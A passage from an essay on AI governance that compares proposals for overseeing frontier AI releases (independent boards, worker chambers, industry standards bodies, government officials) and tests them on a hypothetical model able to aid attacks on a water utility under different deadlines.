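Several members of Meta's Oversight Board think AI companies should also give up part of that decision. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that legislation is necessary, but that companies have moved on to new technology by the time legislators respond to the old. They want each company to set up an independent body whose decisions bind the company and whose funding it cannot take back. Members would come from many regions, serve fixed terms, and lose their seats only for cause. They would judge the company by standards it cannot change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law, and the company would have to reply publicly to their decisions and recommendations.

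Suzanne Nossel, another Board member, makes the related complaint that nobody can enforce Claude's constitution and that it gives Claude's users no rights. Yoshino and Lemos repeat this complaint. Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) also draws on the Board's experience to assess what AI oversight would need. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up before he could hear the Sirens, as a company would bind itself before it had a model it was tempted to release. In October the Board argued for independent oversight in an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

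These people know how such a body works, but they also have an interest in the reputation of the design they recommend. Yoshino was fairly candid about its limits in the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). Before joining, Yoshino kept asking whether the Board's rulings would be binding, for fear of becoming a "heat shield" for Meta. Yet Yoshino now thinks the Board's non-binding recommendations have had more effect than its rulings. Many rulings correct obvious mistakes about single posts, while the recommendations address why the mistakes happened. This suggests that a binding vote matters less than its supporters assume, at least for decisions as small as one post. Releasing a frontier model is a much larger decision, of a kind Meta has never let the Board make.

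Kevin Frazier, one of the hosts, doubted that any board would have the knowledge and time to judge decisions such as whether to build an agent that could replace thousands of workers. Kate Klonick, the other host, said several social media companies had considered oversight boards but decided their reputations were not bad enough to need one. Yoshino expects AI companies to wait for a crisis too.

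Members of the proposed body would answer to very few people. Yoshino and Lemos want it to control its own membership, which protects it from the company but gives it the same weakness as Anthropic's self-selecting trustees. An essay in Just Security raises a similar problem on a larger scale by proposing a network of oversight boards, watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users, all "answerable only to the public interest". In Bovens's sense they would be accountable to nobody, because the public interest is not a person or institution that can question or penalize them.

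### Voters and workers

In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Mackenzie Austin (2026) calls for the public to have more power. Austin quotes Sam Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Austin argues that any system of governance must be representative, transparent and accountable, and that neither the companies nor the Trump administration meets this standard. In late September, for example, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that let them meet to agree on safety standards. The next morning, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission revealed an investigation into several of them.

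OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which will coordinate pre-release testing and incident reports. The developers would answer to this body, which they pay for. They say they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin replies that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees the brokers' authority, while nobody oversees the AI companies' version.

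Austin cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The poll is good evidence that the public wants stricter oversight than it has, but much weaker evidence that it wants a representative body, because someone who wants independent standards may be happy for engineers to write them.

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025) argues that control has to come from inside the company, because regulators always know less than developers and find out later. She proposes adding a second chamber, elected by workers, alongside the board that represents investors. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and each could veto major strategic decisions. This goes further than German codetermination, under which workers elect half of the supervisory board in large companies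 but the investors' chair has the casting vote.

AI workers have shown they care about these risks. Pielemeier counts 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed the July letter asking the US government to help buy time for safety. But employees also have jobs and often shares to protect, and OpenAI's staff helped force Altman's return in 2023. In the water-utility case, the workers' delegates would know which testers to believe and could stop the release. They would answer to the colleagues who elected them, a clearer line of accountability than most of these proposals offer, but the townspeople would have no vote in either chamber.

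### A test for any of these designs

To compare such different arrangements, Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask each company who inside it can say no, who outside it can do anything about a bad decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. They say a good answer has to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation, and that anyone who has never stopped anything should say so.

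OpenAI would do fairly well on the first three. It could name Altman as the person who decides and Zico Kolter as the chair of the committee that can stop him, say that the committee has had this authority since September 2024, and report two formal requests for a delay. But no outsider is known to have observed either delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how often a challenge changed a decision before anyone had to stop it, and OpenAI has not published that number.

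Under the proposal, companies would at first only publish their answers, with contracts and laws to follow. A company can do this with few resources and without slowing down. In a supporting review of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to inspections of missile sites, almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. This is encouraging about how such mechanisms start, but it does not show how many similar first steps failed.

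Another proposal, from Wang's *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), is that developers should control the release of dangerous capabilities, while the organisations that deploy AI should have the final say over what it does in their own work. Wang, who works at a company in Toronto, compared official guidance from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and found more support for spreading responsibility than for letting developers decide everything. If the water utility used an AI agent to run its pumps, its managers would decide whether the agent could open a valve, because they know the local rules and the state of the pipes and would have to explain any flood.

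This approach is sensible for accidents inside an organisation. It does much less to prevent misuse, because an attacker also decides how to use the model and does not intend to answer for it. Someone would still need to be accountable for the decision to release the model.

### Ten days before a rival's launch

Suppose the testers still disagree about the water-utility model, and the competitor announces it will launch a similar one in ten days. The company would host its own model and keep the weights. The table uses simplified versions of three designs above: a government official who can block a release, a board of 21 people who represent those affected and bind the company by majority vote, and a chief executive who must consult named groups and publish reasons. It assumes each was in place before the dispute began.

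| | Official who can block | Representative board of 21 | Chief executive who must consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One official, by order | The members, by recorded vote | The chief executive, by signed decision |
| How fast | Within hours | About a week, if members already know the subject | By a fixed date, such as day nine |
| Who is heard | The company, and anyone the official calls | Engineers, water managers and residents, who also vote | The same groups, who only advise |
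| Who answers | The official, to a superior, legislators and courts | Each member, to a reviewer who can rarely dismiss one | The chief executive, to a reviewer with power over the job |
| After a wrong release | The official orders a withdrawal and may be dismissed | The board votes again, and members may lose reappointment | The company withdraws the model, and the reviewer compares the reasons with the evidence |
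| After a wrong delay | The company appeals | The board votes again | The chief executive reverses the decision |

A national order can cover the competitor too, so the official could hold both models for a week and have outside testers attack a more realistic simulation. Neither of the other two can do this, because their authority is limited to the company. The official's advantage comes from legal reach rather than from being a single person, since a public commission of 21 could have the same reach and an official inside the company would have none.

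An understaffed office would either let models through unchecked or hold up safe ones, depending on whether its silence counts as approval.

The board has time for two meetings if its members can gather. Suppose five of the 21 are residents, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being able to leave work at short notice. All five would attend only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), and at least three would be missing half the time. The engineers would be more likely to come, since their employers may treat the meeting as part of their job. A meeting called at short notice would therefore represent the town less well than the full board would, unless the company paid for substitutes or let members join remotely.

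The competitor's launch would also give members an excuse to approve the model, though a published vote to wait could put pressure on the competitor.

The chief executive could send out questions on day one, collect advice by day five, publish it on day six and decide on day nine. This leaves a few days for a water manager to point out that the simulation had no manual shut-off valve, and for the testers to check whether that matters. But she has the most to lose from the competitor's launch, so this design depends heavily on a reviewer who doesn't share her interest in the revenue.

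### With a year to decide

The official's speed matters little when the question is how much risk to accept from models that do not exist yet. The board's slowness does almost no harm, because the residents have time to learn the subject and can meet in the evenings. If they choose a bad limit, they can revise it before any model approaches it.

Each board member could also write down the highest yearly chance of a successful attack that they would accept, instead of voting for or against one proposal. The board would then adopt the middle figure of the 21. A member who wanted a limit of 1 per cent could not lower a higher result by writing zero, so there would be little reason to exaggerate. But the residents' influence would be modest. If all five wanted less risk than anyone else, the result would be the sixth-lowest of the other 16 members' figures. Without the residents, it would fall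 between the eighth and the ninth.

An official could publish a draft limit, invite comments and answer to legislators for the final version. Unlike the board's limit, it would bind every developer in the country. The chief executive could consult just as widely, but her company would still have an interest in a loose limit.

Responsibility for a mistake is harder to assign in this case. If a model approved under the limit were later used in an attack, the people who set the limit could say that others had applied it badly, and the people who applied it could say that it was too loose. A record of the testers' estimate would help to show which group was at fault. If the testers had put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent and the limit was 1 per cent, whoever approved the release broke the rule. If the limit was 10 per cent, the people who set it would have more to explain.

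### With an hour to decide

If the company has released the model and someone is using it to break into a real water utility, the chief executive can probably act first, because her staff can see the attacker's requests and turn the model off. She would have to consult afterwards and, instead of her duty to respond, would have a few days to explain the shutdown. If she hesitated because of the lost revenue, an official could order the shutdown.

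The Commerce Department acted almost that fast in June. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard process for such cases and no proportionate remedies. A law could let the official block the attacker's accounts or disable the model's hacking abilities before cutting off all users. It could also make the order expire after a week unless a court or a larger body renewed it, so that an official who acted on poor evidence would soon have to defend the order.

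The board could not meet in an hour, but it could have decided in advance what should trigger a shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a preset amount. Similarly, a confirmed break-in at a real utility could trigger a shutdown of the model, and the board could meet within days to decide whether to restore it. Board members would answer for choosing the trigger and for deciding whether to restore the model, while the staff on duty would answer for following the rule.

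Acting before consulting is easier to justify here because the company can restore a hosted model after a false alarm. If it had published the weights, the official, the board and the chief executive could do little except warn the utilities.
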